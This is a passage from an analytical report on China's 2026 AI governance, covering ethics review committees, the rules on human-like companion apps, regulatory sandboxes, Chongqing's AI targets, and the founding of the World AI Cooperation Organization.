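段 and colleagues think human-like AI is likely to be on this list, and that companion robots could fall directly into the first group. A phone app is harder to classify because it can strongly affect emotions, but "human–machine integration" might refer only to closer physical links, such as brain implants.

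If the start-up's app is on the list, the company first needs its own committee's approval. It then applies to the provincial authorities, while companies owned by the central government apply to a ministry. The expert panel checks whether the committee's opinion followed the rules and was reasonable. The committee makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion, then checks the project at least every six months.

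Article 26 lets a project skip the expert panel if it already goes through registration, filing or approval under other AI rules and those procedures include ethical requirements. The second group on the list closely resembles the services that must register with the CAC because they can influence the public. If officials decide that this registration includes ethical requirements, many of the most widely used systems could avoid the panel. This would spare companies duplicate paperwork, but the CAC's filing tests focus on training data and answers rather than on whether a product makes people dependent.

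### The rules on human-like AI

The plan's list of AI Plus projects promotes companionship apps, but regulators restricted them within a year of the Party Recommendations. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025, and five agencies issued the final *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) on 10 April, effective 15 July. Unlike the ethics measures, these measures are a departmental rule and set their own fines.

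The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide sustained emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. The December draft did not include the word "sustained". The final version also expressly excludes customer service, study tools and work assistants, unless they involve such interaction.

The start-up would have to build or change the following parts of its app.

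| Part of the app | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Sign-up | Ask for age and other necessary details, such as a guardian or emergency contact |
| Conversation | Make clear that the user is talking to AI, and give a reminder after every two hours of continuous use |
| Exit | Stop promptly when the user asks, without prolonging the conversation |
| Chat history | Let users copy and delete it, and get separate consent before training on sensitive personal information |
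| Characters for under-18s | Remove virtual partners, virtual relatives and other intimate relationships |
| Accounts for under-14s | Get consent from a parent or other guardian |
| Minor mode | Offer time limits and reminders of reality, and let guardians receive alerts, block characters and limit spending |
| Safety assessment | Send a report to the provincial CAC office at launch, after major changes, and on reaching 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users |

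The exit requirement makes part of the 2021 norms enforceable. A provider would now have a legal problem if its character responded to "goodbye" by pleading with the user to stay.

#### Emotional dependence

Article 8 prohibits providers from pleasing users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. It also prohibits emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Under Article 10, a company may not aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction. This rule could affect how the start-up makes money, since a subscription business has a reason to keep people talking.

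If the company notices signs of excessive dependence, it must remind the user prominently that the content comes from AI. But the rules don't define dependence, and the app may record the same three hours a day for a housebound user who sees family every evening as for one who has stopped seeing friends.

Zhang Linghan, who worked on one of the scholars' drafts of an AI law, told 南方都市报's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) that these unclear thresholds are the biggest difficulty. Companies have no numerical standard for when they have encouraged addiction or when a user's emotions require human intervention. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* adds that dependence is not a separate category in the required safety assessment. Assessors look at usage time and general safeguards, which may reveal dependence only indirectly.

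#### Minors and older users

The ban on virtual partners and relatives applies to everyone under 18, even if a parent gives permission. Other virtual companions remain legal for minors, so the start-up could offer a 15-year-old a language tutor with a friendly personality.

The company must identify minors while protecting their privacy. China's identity system makes this easier than in many countries, but a child can still register with an adult's phone or identity number. A People's Daily commentary, *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, criticized earlier apps' modes for minors as often a formality that teenagers could easily avoid.

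The rules encourage companion services for older people and add protections. Providers must give guidance on healthy use, display risks prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. The December draft would also have banned services that imitate an older user's relatives. The final version drops that ban, so a widow may talk to an AI version of her late husband if the service follows the general rules on manipulation and personal data.

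董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for identifying vulnerable users by age alone and want regulators to consider mental condition as well. Under the current rules, a 40-year-old with severe depression gets the general protections but no special mode, while a healthy 70-year-old gets extra guidance.

#### Crisis response

If a user shows extreme emotions, the app must generate calming content and encourage the person to seek help. If a user clearly faces a major financial loss or a threat to life, such as suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

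The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user expressed suicidal intent. The final text lets the company decide how to intervene. This is cheaper for a small developer, but a user in danger may be left talking to the same system that failed to help.

Contacting a relative can also do harm. A teenager might confide in the app because of violence at home, and the guardian who receives the call could be the person responsible. The rules allow companies to call an emergency contact instead, but a child's emergency contact may be that same guardian. The rules contain no specific exception for such cases.

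If a company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, officials can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health.

### What happened to companion apps

The largest companies kept their general assistants running but removed features instead of testing what the rules allowed. According to Just Security, ByteDance and Alibaba shut down custom AI characters on or around 15 July in Doubao (about 345 million monthly users in March 2026) and Qwen (about 166 million). Tencent had done the same in Yuanbao on 30 June.

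Zhang told 南方都市报 that closing the whole feature was safer than checking each character. Users had created too many for the platforms to inspect, Zhang said, and a character presented as a tool could become a companion if it had emotional memory. Doubao cited a "product adjustment". In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), an industry observer said that limited commercial prospects might also have played a part.

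The closures relieved some parents but were a loss for users. Just Security reports that some users had spent years training characters to speak like dead relatives or partners, and had about ten days' notice. Doubao let users view and export their conversations until it deleted the data on 15 October.

ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app. Maoxiang's mode for minors offered only four characters: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. But the app's privacy policy said only that it "may" require age verification, and users or guardians generally had to turn on this mode themselves.

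Developers of smaller apps responded unevenly. 南方都市报 had tested several of the apps in the spring and found sexualised characters and modes for minors that users could skip. After its investigation, the local CAC office in Hangzhou had the app EchoMe removed from stores, and the company prepared a version with real-name checks for adults. Another app, MoMood, suspended its service to make changes. A third added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters after 15 July, including one presented as a minor.

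On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online, with unsuitable AI characters among its targets, as 南方都市报's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026) reported. So far the rules have changed the biggest services fastest, though some of the worst content was on small ones. Users who move from Doubao to a poorly run app could be less protected.

### Whose values do the ethics rules protect?

The six subjects of an AI ethics review mostly concern people who use AI or are affected by it. Geopolitechs finds them broadly similar to Western frameworks such as the OECD's AI principles, but with more emphasis on control and risk prevention. None of the six mentions socialism or the Party.

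Other parts of the rules do protect the political order. The ethics measures list public order among the interests that can make a review necessary. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the 2025 draft, describes the committees' purpose as confirming that technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". The companion rules are more explicit, requiring training data to conform to "socialist core values" and barring characters from promoting "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of history that challenge the Party's version.

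These aims often support each other. A ban on encouraging self-harm, for example, protects users and is not a distinctively socialist demand. The aims conflict when an adult wants something the state dislikes, such as an AI companion that will criticise the Party's history. The state's preference then overrides the user's choice, even if the conversation would not harm the user.

Emotional dependence falls between the two because the rules protect a user's real relationships as well as the user. 辛艳艳 (2026) compared the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and found that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide what relationship they want with it, and intervene mainly to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide. The Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and expects developers to build social values into the product. It can address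 harm that a suicide-prevention rule would miss, but it also gives officials more say over which relationships count as healthy.

### Can a company review itself?

An ethics committee inside a company has a conflict of interest, because the company pays for the committee, chooses its members and loses money if they reject a profitable product. The start-up's committee, for example, might have to tell the founders that the feature users like most is also the most likely to make users dependent.

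Some companies have already set up ethics committees. The social app Soul established an AI ethics and governance committee in June 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会* (2026), and the robot maker UBTech has one too. The existence of these committees is weak evidence that they are independent, since both companies sell products that depend on emotional interaction with users. Tian Feng, who heads an AI research institute, told 南方都市报 that there is a "systemic gap" between platforms' ability to review themselves and the risks of their content. He was talking about content checks, but a company would face similar pressures when running an ethics committee.

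The ethics measures require companies to ensure that their committees can work independently, register them on a national platform, and submit annual reports. A service centre may not carry out both the first review and the re-examination of the same project. The expert panel, which is outside the company, also checks projects on the high-risk list. Internal review has a practical advantage too, because employees can see a design months before a regulator does and understand how it works.

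These safeguards are strongest where the panel is involved, but Article 26 lets many projects avoid it. A committee may invite outside advisers with no direct interest in the project, but they cannot vote. The measures also do not require a company to publish its committee's decisions, so users cannot find out whether the committee has ever refused anything.

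## How are deployment targets and safety duties reconciled in practice?

Officials have to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030 while strengthening registration, assessment and risk management. These tasks can conflict because safety checks take time and money that companies would rather spend on reaching customers. The plan names three ways to regulate without slowing adoption too much. Chapter 5, on emerging industries, calls for exploring "sandbox regulation" and trigger-based regulation. Chapter 14, on AI governance, calls for tiered management.

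Chapter 5 covers robots and intelligent driving, but also subjects well beyond AI, including quantum technology, nuclear fusion and 6G networks. It also calls only for officials to "explore" sandboxes, so they could try them for drones and new medicines but never for chatbots.

### Sandboxes, triggers and tiers

In a regulatory sandbox, firms test a product in a limited trial under supervision and relaxed rules. Under trigger-based regulation, officials let a technology develop and step in when a defined risk appears.

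Suppose a company builds a delivery robot that finds its own way along pavements. In a sandbox, a city might suspend a rule against unattended machines on pavements and let ten robots work in one district. Under trigger-based regulation, the company could sell robots across the city until, for example, injuries passed a set number. Under tiered management, the same robot would face few checks in a fenced warehouse and many outside a primary school.

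A city could use all three together, but each can fail. A trial of ten robots in a quiet district may reveal little about how they would perform in a crowded one. A trigger works only if somebody counts the injuries and the harm is small enough to accept while officials wait. Tiers require officials to know how people will use a product, which is difficult with a general-purpose model that can both draft letters and give medical advice.

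The NDRC has promised a guide to classifying AI uses, which might supply the tiers. But 第一财经 described the guide as part of efforts to expand AI Plus, so it could classify uses by how ready they are for adoption rather than how dangerous they are.

### Driverless cars as a sandbox

In DigiChina's collection, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, uses driverless cars to explain why a government might want sandboxes. She points out that lawmakers did not design existing rules for fully driverless vehicles on public roads, so unless the law changes, the technology stays in the laboratory, however well it works. Chinese regulators therefore marked out experimental zones, authorised pilot programmes and gradually wrote rules on liability, insurance and technical standards.

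By March 2026, according to Zhang, robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, while US authorities had allowed commercial service in only six, although companies such as Waymo had begun experimenting years earlier. She attributes the difference to China's hierarchical political system, which can quickly align legislation, permits and local trials once leaders decide an industry is strategic. Slower, more decentralised systems can better protect personal liberty and public safety, so she does not conclude that China is simply better at regulation.

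The number of cities reflects how readily governments grant permission and does not measure how safe the cars are. Still, the example suggests that a sandbox can support safety as well as faster deployment, because the trials gave officials a reason to work out who should pay for crashes before driverless cars became common.

Chatbots are different because no traffic law kept them off the market. A sandbox is less useful to a company that can already file its model with the CAC and launch. It would help more where an older law blocks a use of AI, for example if a hospital wanted an AI system to prescribe medicine without a doctor's signature.

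### The cost of waiting for a trigger

Zhang describes trigger-based regulation as the opposite approach, in which the state accepts uncertainty at first and often delays broad rules until problems become highly visible, systematic and politically important. She thinks this tolerance was central to the early growth of China's internet economy, and sees a similar attitude toward generative AI.

She says the drawback is that regulation can swing sharply, which frightens investors and entrepreneurs. Her example is China's previous crackdown on technology companies, which began in late 2020 after years of lenient treatment.

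Officials could reduce these swings by publishing the triggers in advance. If the robot company knew that a third serious injury would suspend its permit, it could watch its own record and slow down in time. It could not prepare this way for public anger over a video. The plan defines no triggers, and Zhang's account suggests that political attention has often served as one.

Her description of generative AI fits some risks better than others. China requires public chatbots to be registered and tested before launch to control what they say. It is closer to waiting for a trigger before regulating what models can do, since the national standard does not test for dangerous abilities.

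The rules on AI companions show that change can be abrupt even when officials give notice. The CAC had published a draft months earlier, but the biggest platforms still removed custom characters altogether. In a headline, 每日经济新闻 attributed this to both compliance pressure and computing costs. A longer transition or a clearer definition of emotional dependence might have helped.

Waiting for an accident before acting is most dangerous when the first accident could be very large. If a model helped someone shut down a power grid, officials would certainly pay attention, but only after the blackout. For such risks, they would have to act on warning signs from tests, so someone would have to run those tests.

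### What the NDRC promised in November 2026

At a press conference on new sources of growth on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC explained how the government intends to combine development and safety. The NDRC planned to cover security separately in the same series of press conferences. According to 周, Wang said safety should run through the research, use and governance of AI. He also said regulation had to suit a field that is new, changes quickly and has a wide reach.

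Written policy supports some of Wang's promises more than others. Some have a basis in the five-year plan or existing rules, while others more closely match the AI plan that the city of Chongqing published in July.

| Promise | Text that supports it | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI sandboxes for different fields, with procedures for applying, testing, operating and leaving | The five-year plan calls for exploring sandboxes, and Chongqing's plan for setting one up | Which rules officials will relax |
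| Reasonable transition periods | Chongqing's plan calls for exploring them | How long they will last |
| Compliance guidance, assessment, advice and certification | The AI ethics measures provide for service centres, and Chongqing's plan for more professional services | Who will pay, and whether advisers may also certify |
| Companies disclose risks and report safety incidents and vulnerabilities | The generative AI measures require reports of illegal output | Which other incidents count, and how quickly companies must report them |
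| Periodic review of rules, with changes to those that no longer fit | Chongqing's plan calls for evaluating, revising and repealing rules | Who will do the review, and how often |
| Regulators recognise one another's results | The ethics measures let some projects skip the expert panel if another procedure covers ethics | Which results are interchangeable |

Chongqing's plan can support these promises only within the city. A company in another province would need a document from the national government or its own local government before relying on a transition period.

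#### Entry, exit and room for error

A sandbox trial needs exit rules, because without an end date it becomes an exemption. When its trial ends, the robot company should either meet the normal rules, get them permanently changed, or take its robots off the street. Otherwise it could keep an advantage over competitors that never entered the sandbox.

Wang also said officials would prepare "risk buffer" plans, which he did not explain, and allow more room for trial and error. For delivery robots, the buffers might include insurance and an operator who can stop a machine remotely. Companies would learn from the errors, but some errors could harm pedestrians who had not agreed to take part. A sandbox therefore needs rules on compensation and public notice as well as on which firms may join.

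#### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting could be the most valuable of these promises for safety, because regulators cannot intervene in time if they don't know what is going wrong. Wang said the government would "push" developers and operators to report, which is weaker than announcing a duty. China's general cybersecurity rules already require reports of some network incidents and software flaws, but a robot that ignores a command to stop might not count as either.

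Companies also have a reason to withhold reports that could lead to a fine or suspension. Officials could test a solution in a sandbox by making prompt reporting a condition of entry and promising not to punish honest reports. Wang did not propose this, but it would connect two of his promises and give regulators evidence for setting triggers.

#### Cheaper compliance

Several of the promises are meant to reduce the cost of compliance. Wang spoke of industry-specific guidance and clear, predictable requirements. These measures would help small firms most, since a large platform can afford its own compliance department.

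Mutual recognition of test results could save duplicate work, but it is safe only when both regulators are testing for the same thing. The CAC's tests for political and harmful content do not measure whether a model can read an X-ray. If a health regulator accepted a CAC pass as a general safety certificate, hospitals would have little evidence that the model reads X-rays accurately.

Wang also promised better technical tools for tracing people who misuse AI, protection for older people and minors, and guidance against addiction and emotional dependence. Regulators can already enforce the companion rules in these areas.

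#### A project list for deployment

At the same press conference, Wang's colleague Ren Zhongbao said the NDRC and other departments had launched a first batch of 136 major projects for applying new technology. The projects are meant to show whether a technology and its business model work, to develop supply chains, and to help form industry standards. They belong to emerging industries in general, so 136 is not a count of AI projects.

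Ren added that these industries should grow only if they are safe. Companies could already take part in listed projects, as Ren had promised, but the sandboxes Wang promised still needed rules on who could enter.

### Chongqing's targets

Chongqing, a province-level municipality in south-western China, has an AI plan dated 31 July 2026, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). The plan sets 13 targets, of which the two on safety are binding and the eleven on growth, resources or events are indicative. The table gives both safety targets and six of the others.

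| Target | 2025 | 2030 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of new AI devices, agents and similar applications | Not given | 90 percent | Indicative |
| Size of the core industries of the intelligent economy | Not given | 250 billion yuan | Indicative |
| AI companies | 392 | 1,000 | Indicative |
| Computing power for AI, in petaflops | 30,000 | 150,000 | Indicative |
| High-quality datasets | 85 | 5,000 | Indicative |
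| Combined AI Plus applications | 30 | 200 | Indicative |
| Illegal information in training data | Not given | At most 5 percent | Binding |
| Acceptable content from models | Not given | At least 90 percent | Binding |

The plan's text is slightly more ambitious than its table, since it treats the first two figures as levels to exceed.

A simple count suggests that growth matters far more to Chongqing than safety does. The legal labels suggest the opposite, since on paper it would be less serious for the city to miss its industry target than its target for acceptable answers.

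The safety targets are not very demanding, however. They match the 5 percent limit and the 90 percent pass mark in the national standard for generative AI, which companies already have good reason to meet. If Chongqing's 5 percent limit applies to the finished training data, it is slightly looser than the 96 percent pass rate the standard requires after filtering.

The city's plan does not specify whether every model must meet the targets or only the average across models. If nine models scored 95 percent and a tenth scored 50, the average would be 90.5 percent, so the city would reach its target with one very unsafe model in use.

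A note under the table weakens the targets further. It describes all the indicators as guidance on the direction of development and a reference for policy, and adds that they do not cap the number of firms that may enter the market. The note may be meant mainly to reassure investors about market access, but it also describes the binding targets as guidance, which is in tension with calling them binding.

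The two binding targets also measure only a small part of what Chongqing intends to deploy. The city aims to build 50 AI factories, 50 AI schools, 30 AI hospitals and 15 AI care homes. A factory robot could give only acceptable answers and still injure a worker with its arm, and neither target would count the injury.

### Chongqing's safety measures

The plan's chapter on safety is much broader than its two targets. Among other measures, it calls for the city to:

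- monitor the capabilities of AI models
- apply strict entry requirements and continuing supervision to high-risk uses, and lighter supervision to low-risk ones
- write safety checks for different grades of AI product
- regularly inspect AI chips, basic software, open-source models and development tools for risks
- explore limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents
- set up a regulatory sandbox and a testing system
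- build an automatic safety cut-off and "one-click control"
- strengthen ethics reviews and the protection of users' privacy
- mark down the credit records of those who abuse the technology, advertise falsely or hide defects

Some of this goes further than the national plan, which does not mention an automatic cut-off for AI. Chongqing seems to have taken the cut-off from the national AI Safety Governance Framework. Monitoring what models can do could also reveal dangers that testing their answers would miss. But the city does not say which capabilities it would monitor, and another chapter describes model testing mainly as a way to improve performance and suit models to particular industries.

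The rule on high-risk uses is the clearest local version of tiered management. It is based on both the setting and the level of risk, so the same model could face different rules in a shop and an operating theatre. The chapter gives no examples of high-risk uses and does not name the office that would refuse entry.

This omission matters for the city's own projects as well as for companies. Chongqing plans to use AI to help with evidence and case handling, and to analyse the risk posed by "key individuals", officials' term for people the police watch closely. A mistake in such a system could lead police to the wrong person. The plan does not specify whether these uses count as high-risk, or whether one city department could stop another from launching them.

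Chongqing uses "sandbox" for two things. One is the regulatory sandbox, which appears in the safety chapter. The other is a "skills sandbox", a technical environment where agents can make mistakes and improve without affecting real systems. An agent could pass through the skills sandbox without any regulator taking part.

The plan also offers safety and compliance testing to one-person companies that use AI to do the work of a larger staff. The city wants to attract these companies and promises them access to models and cheap data as well. Someone who runs a business alone could hardly afford a specialist in AI rules, so the testing is a practical example of the services Wang described.

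#### What changed after the draft

An earlier version for public comment, 重庆市发展和改革委员会's *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*, promised that by 2030 every key industry would undergo safety assessments and every high-risk algorithm a compliance review. The final version says only that the city's safety governance system and regulatory framework should be basically sound.

The earlier promise would have been easier to check, because an auditor could have listed the high-risk algorithms and looked for any that nobody had reviewed. But it would also have required the city to define "key industry" and "high-risk" and to find enough qualified reviewers. That may be why officials dropped it, though the final plan does not explain the change.

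A third binding target in the draft required at least 60 percent of core AI hardware and software to be Chinese-made substitutes for foreign products. The draft listed this target under "safe and controllable", next to the targets on training data and model output. Because it concerned dependence on foreign suppliers, its removal is weak evidence of how the city treats dangerous models.

The growth targets also changed, and the changes are hard to interpret. The target for 2030 was 50 billion yuan for the "core AI industry" in the draft and 250 billion for the "core industries of the intelligent economy" in the final plan. Much of the fivefold increase may come from counting more kinds of business. The number of AI companies listed for 2025 also rose, from 89 in the draft to 392 in the final plan, presumably because officials changed the definition.

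According to the draft, Chongqing had seven filed generative AI services and six registered apps. The two binding targets may therefore have applied to few local models at first, though residents also use services that companies filed elsewhere.

Xiamen and Hangzhou instead published draft AI regulations in the same month. Local regulations can bind companies, which a city's development plan normally cannot, so these two cities may end up with more enforceable duties than Chongqing, although Chongqing has clearer numbers.

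### How commentators read the balance

Commentators disagree about how strongly the national plan promotes AI. In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a Caixin commentary, Chen (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" and contrasts it with the success of Chinese developers, who had made seven of the 28 smartest language models on one index in March 2026. According to Caixin's AI-generated summary, the caution stems from fear of labour-market disruption, especially for science and engineering students, and state funding favours industrial automation over the most advanced AI research.

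Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics sees much more urgency, noting in DigiChina's collection that point after point calls for officials to "accelerate" the development or spread of AI. The plan also uses military language about storming fortified positions and winning the strategic initiative. He finds this strikingly similar to the US AI Action Plan, which also treats AI as crucial to competition between countries. The biggest difference he identifies is that the American plan concentrates on removing barriers to AI, while China's gives the government a larger part in supplying chips, computing power and data.

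Johanna Costigan finds China restrained specifically about artificial general intelligence. She contrasts this with American debate, which follows predictions from the leading AI companies. She thinks it is prudent to explore the technology without staking the country's future on it.

aisafetychina, a newsletter from the organisation Concordia AI, considers the amount of AI safety content notable for a broad economic and social plan.

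These views conflict less than they seem to. Chen and Costigan mainly discuss how strongly the plan bets on more advanced AI, while Chorzempa also considers the push to use existing systems. A government can be in no rush to build superintelligence and still want AI in factories quickly. This restraint is not a safety duty, however, because it does not limit the models a company may build.

Officials' targets, public money and the power to refuse approval are better guides to whether deployment outweighs safety than the amount of safety content. A long passage on risk management may change less than a short rule that allows an inspector to stop a product.

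### Does deployment outweigh safety?

#### What officials are measured on

The evidence mostly suggests that China sets targets for AI adoption rather than safety. The national plan has no headline indicator for AI safety, while the State Council's AI Plus policy sets adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. Chongqing is an exception because it has binding safety targets, but these largely repeat an existing standard.

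Numerical targets can strongly affect what local officials do. In DigiChina's collection, Kendra Schaefer links local governments' ill-planned data centres to the digitalisation targets they were trying to meet. Under adoption targets, a hospital might similarly buy AI software to raise the count and then find no good use for it.

An accident can damage an official's career even if no target covers it. But this threat is less regular than the pressure of a yearly target, and officials can hope that any accident happens after they have moved to another post.

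#### Where the money goes

Most of the visible funding supports AI development and use. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that major Chinese banks began expanding lending to technology firms in March 2026, with some aiming for about 30 percent growth in loans to innovative companies. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had already reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. These figures cover all technology, so AI companies received only part of this lending.

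Chongqing likewise promises vouchers for computing power, investment funds and loans that companies can secure with their algorithms or data. It also plans to build AI safety testing facilities, but gives no budget for them. Support for industry probably far exceeds spending on safety, but neither the national plan nor Chongqing's gives a figure for safety spending from which to calculate the gap.

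Public procurement could also improve safety. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management explains that Zhipu AI adapted its models to Chinese chips because compatibility had become a practical requirement for large public contracts. Government buyers could likewise require tests for dangerous abilities, which would give companies seeking those contracts a commercial reason to run the tests, even without a new law.

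#### Who can say no

The power of regulators and ethics committees to refuse AI services and projects is the strongest evidence against the claim. The CAC can withhold the filing a public chatbot needs, and regulators can suspend a service or have app stores remove it. An ethics committee can reject a project before launch. The rules on AI companions led large platforms to drop features, despite the push for adoption.

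Cloud computing is another example. The plan encourages companies to move their work to public clouds, and the cybersecurity analyst Mei Danowski notes that it also adds security assessments for cloud services. If a cloud service failed its assessment, AI companies that depend on it could be affected even if their own models had no fault.

The NDRC, by contrast, leads on AI Plus and now promises to support AI sandboxes, so the body that promotes adoption may help decide where to relax the rules. In July, Wang had listed five priorities for the AI industry, with safety and control last, according to *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (每日经济新闻, 2026). The order need not be a ranking, and he did say that AI must remain under human control. But a separate safety regulator with a veto over each sandbox would be a stronger safeguard than a promise from the agency responsible for growth.

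Existing vetoes also cover some dangers much better than others. Officials have detailed tests for what a public chatbot says, especially about politics, and real power over it. They have also shown they will sacrifice some growth to protect minors. They have far less control over a powerful model that a company uses only internally. The employment policy of October 2026 has a similar weakness, since reviewers can identify a serious risk to jobs without having to reject the project.

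The claim that deployment outweighs safety is wrong about political content and increasingly doubtful about emotional harm to children. But it fits dangerous capabilities well, because no regulator has to test a model for them before a company deploys it. Chongqing's strict entry rule could begin to change this if the city gave a named office the staff to test high-risk systems and the authority to reject them.

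## How does the plan fit China's proposals for international AI governance?

The plan's international AI clauses mostly take up proposals that Chinese diplomats had already made abroad. Section 3 of Chapter 14 calls for China to participate actively in the international governance of AI, digital currencies and cross-border data flows. It also commits the government to push for an AI governance framework open to all countries and to help developing countries build AI capacity. Chapter 24 calls for China to make proposals on AI rules.

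The global cooperation item in Box 10 is more concrete. It names WAICO, an International AI Application Cooperation Centre, and an AI platform under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. It encourages "countries concerned" to jointly write regulatory frameworks, technical standards and ethics guidelines, and calls for faster work on open-source technology.

These clauses matter mainly inside the Chinese state, where a ministry seeking funds for WAICO can now cite Box 10. They place no duties on foreign governments.

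### The proposals behind the clauses

| Clause in the plan | Earlier Chinese proposal | What the plan adds |
|---|---|---|
| A governance framework with broad participation | Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023) | A place among the state's tasks up to 2030 |
| Support for AI capacity in the Global South | UN resolution and action plan on capacity-building (2024) | A related idea, computing infrastructure abroad, which officials are to explore |
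| Shared regulatory frameworks, standards and ethics guidelines | Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) | A narrower group, the "countries concerned" |
| WAICO | Proposal of July 2025 | Priority in state planning and funding |

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing in October 2023. The initiative is a short statement of principles that calls for respect for national sovereignty, a larger voice for developing countries, and tests based on an AI system's level of risk. It also calls on developers to keep AI under human control and on governments to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing it. It opposes exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back, which reads as a complaint about US export controls.

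The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the full text published by Xinhua, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". Its 13 points cover infrastructure, data, energy use, open-source development and standards. One point, on safety, calls for risk testing, sharing information about threats, and emergency response.

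The plan leaves most of this safety content out of its international clauses. Neither Section 3 nor the global item in Box 10 mentions AI risk, loss of control or misuse, although a shared "regulatory framework" could cover all of them. Risk management appears in the domestic part of Chapter 14, while the international part covers access, openness and development. The plan contains clear instructions to set up WAICO but none to make it deal with dangerous AI.

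### Help for developing countries

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on AI capacity-building that China had drafted and that had more than 140 co-sponsors. China followed that September with an action plan that offered developing countries ten training programmes and seminars by the end of 2025.

Training officials is useful but doesn't give a country computers, data or engineers. The Fudan report on global governance trends, released at the 2026 Shanghai conference, argues that cooperation must go beyond equipment sales, access to platforms and short courses. The needs it lists include local computing power, models for languages with little digital text, and tools for assessing safety. It notes that only about 1,500 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have enough digital material to train a model on.

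If Tanzania's health ministry adapted a Chinese open-weight model to answer patients' questions in Swahili, China's rules on generative AI would not protect those patients, because they are outside mainland China. Any tests the model had passed for filing in China would provide little evidence about the quality of its medical advice in Swahili. The ministry would need people who could test the answers and a way to learn about flaws others had found in the same model. The effect of China's offers on safety abroad depends on whether they include this support as well as the model.

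The plan's clause on capacity gives no figures for money, trainees or computing power, so the government could carry it out with more seminars or with data centres.

### From a proposal to a treaty organisation

The Chinese government proposed a global AI cooperation organisation the same day it released the Action Plan. CGTN (2026) presents the idea as a response to the Global South's call to close the gap in digital and AI technology. Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said in 2025 that the body would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

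In June 2026, at a press conference on a white paper about global governance, Chinese officials said they were stepping up preparations for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The signing took place in Shanghai on 16 July, the day before the annual AI conference opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

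#### Who has joined

Twenty-nine countries signed on the first day. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia were among the Asian signatories. Neither the United States nor any member of the European Union signed that day.

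Eight more countries signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July, according to 千龙网's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026): Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. This brought the number of signatories to 37. The Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members in November, so either another country signed later or the count of 37 left out China.

The members include Brazil and Indonesia, which are large democracies with their own AI policies, and several other countries with close political ties to Beijing. Many more governments attended the Shanghai conference than signed. The conference drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

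#### What the agreement provides

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. It is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and promote cooperation and global governance, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' report on the signing ceremony (2026). Its stated aim is for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Chapter 14 of the plan sets the same three goals for China's domestic environment, so language from Chinese domestic policy now appears in an international treaty.

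The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists three main functions for the organisation in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open-source development. Six RCC members signed on the first day.

The agreement also has provisions on organs, decision-making and membership, according to Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), but the official summaries don't describe them. The summaries give no voting rule, no formula for members' contributions and no number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect.

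The voting rule will largely decide how much control China has. If each member has one vote, 20 small countries could outvote China. If decisions need consensus, China could block any standard it disliked, but so could any other member. Funding could matter as much as votes, because a body that gets most of its budget from one government has reason to avoid offending it, whatever the treaty's rules are.

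#### Does WAICO have a safety mandate?

The RCC lists promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI among WAICO's objectives, but the published summaries don't describe any power to enforce this aim. None of the functions the RCC lists involves inspecting laboratories, testing models for dangerous abilities or investigating accidents.

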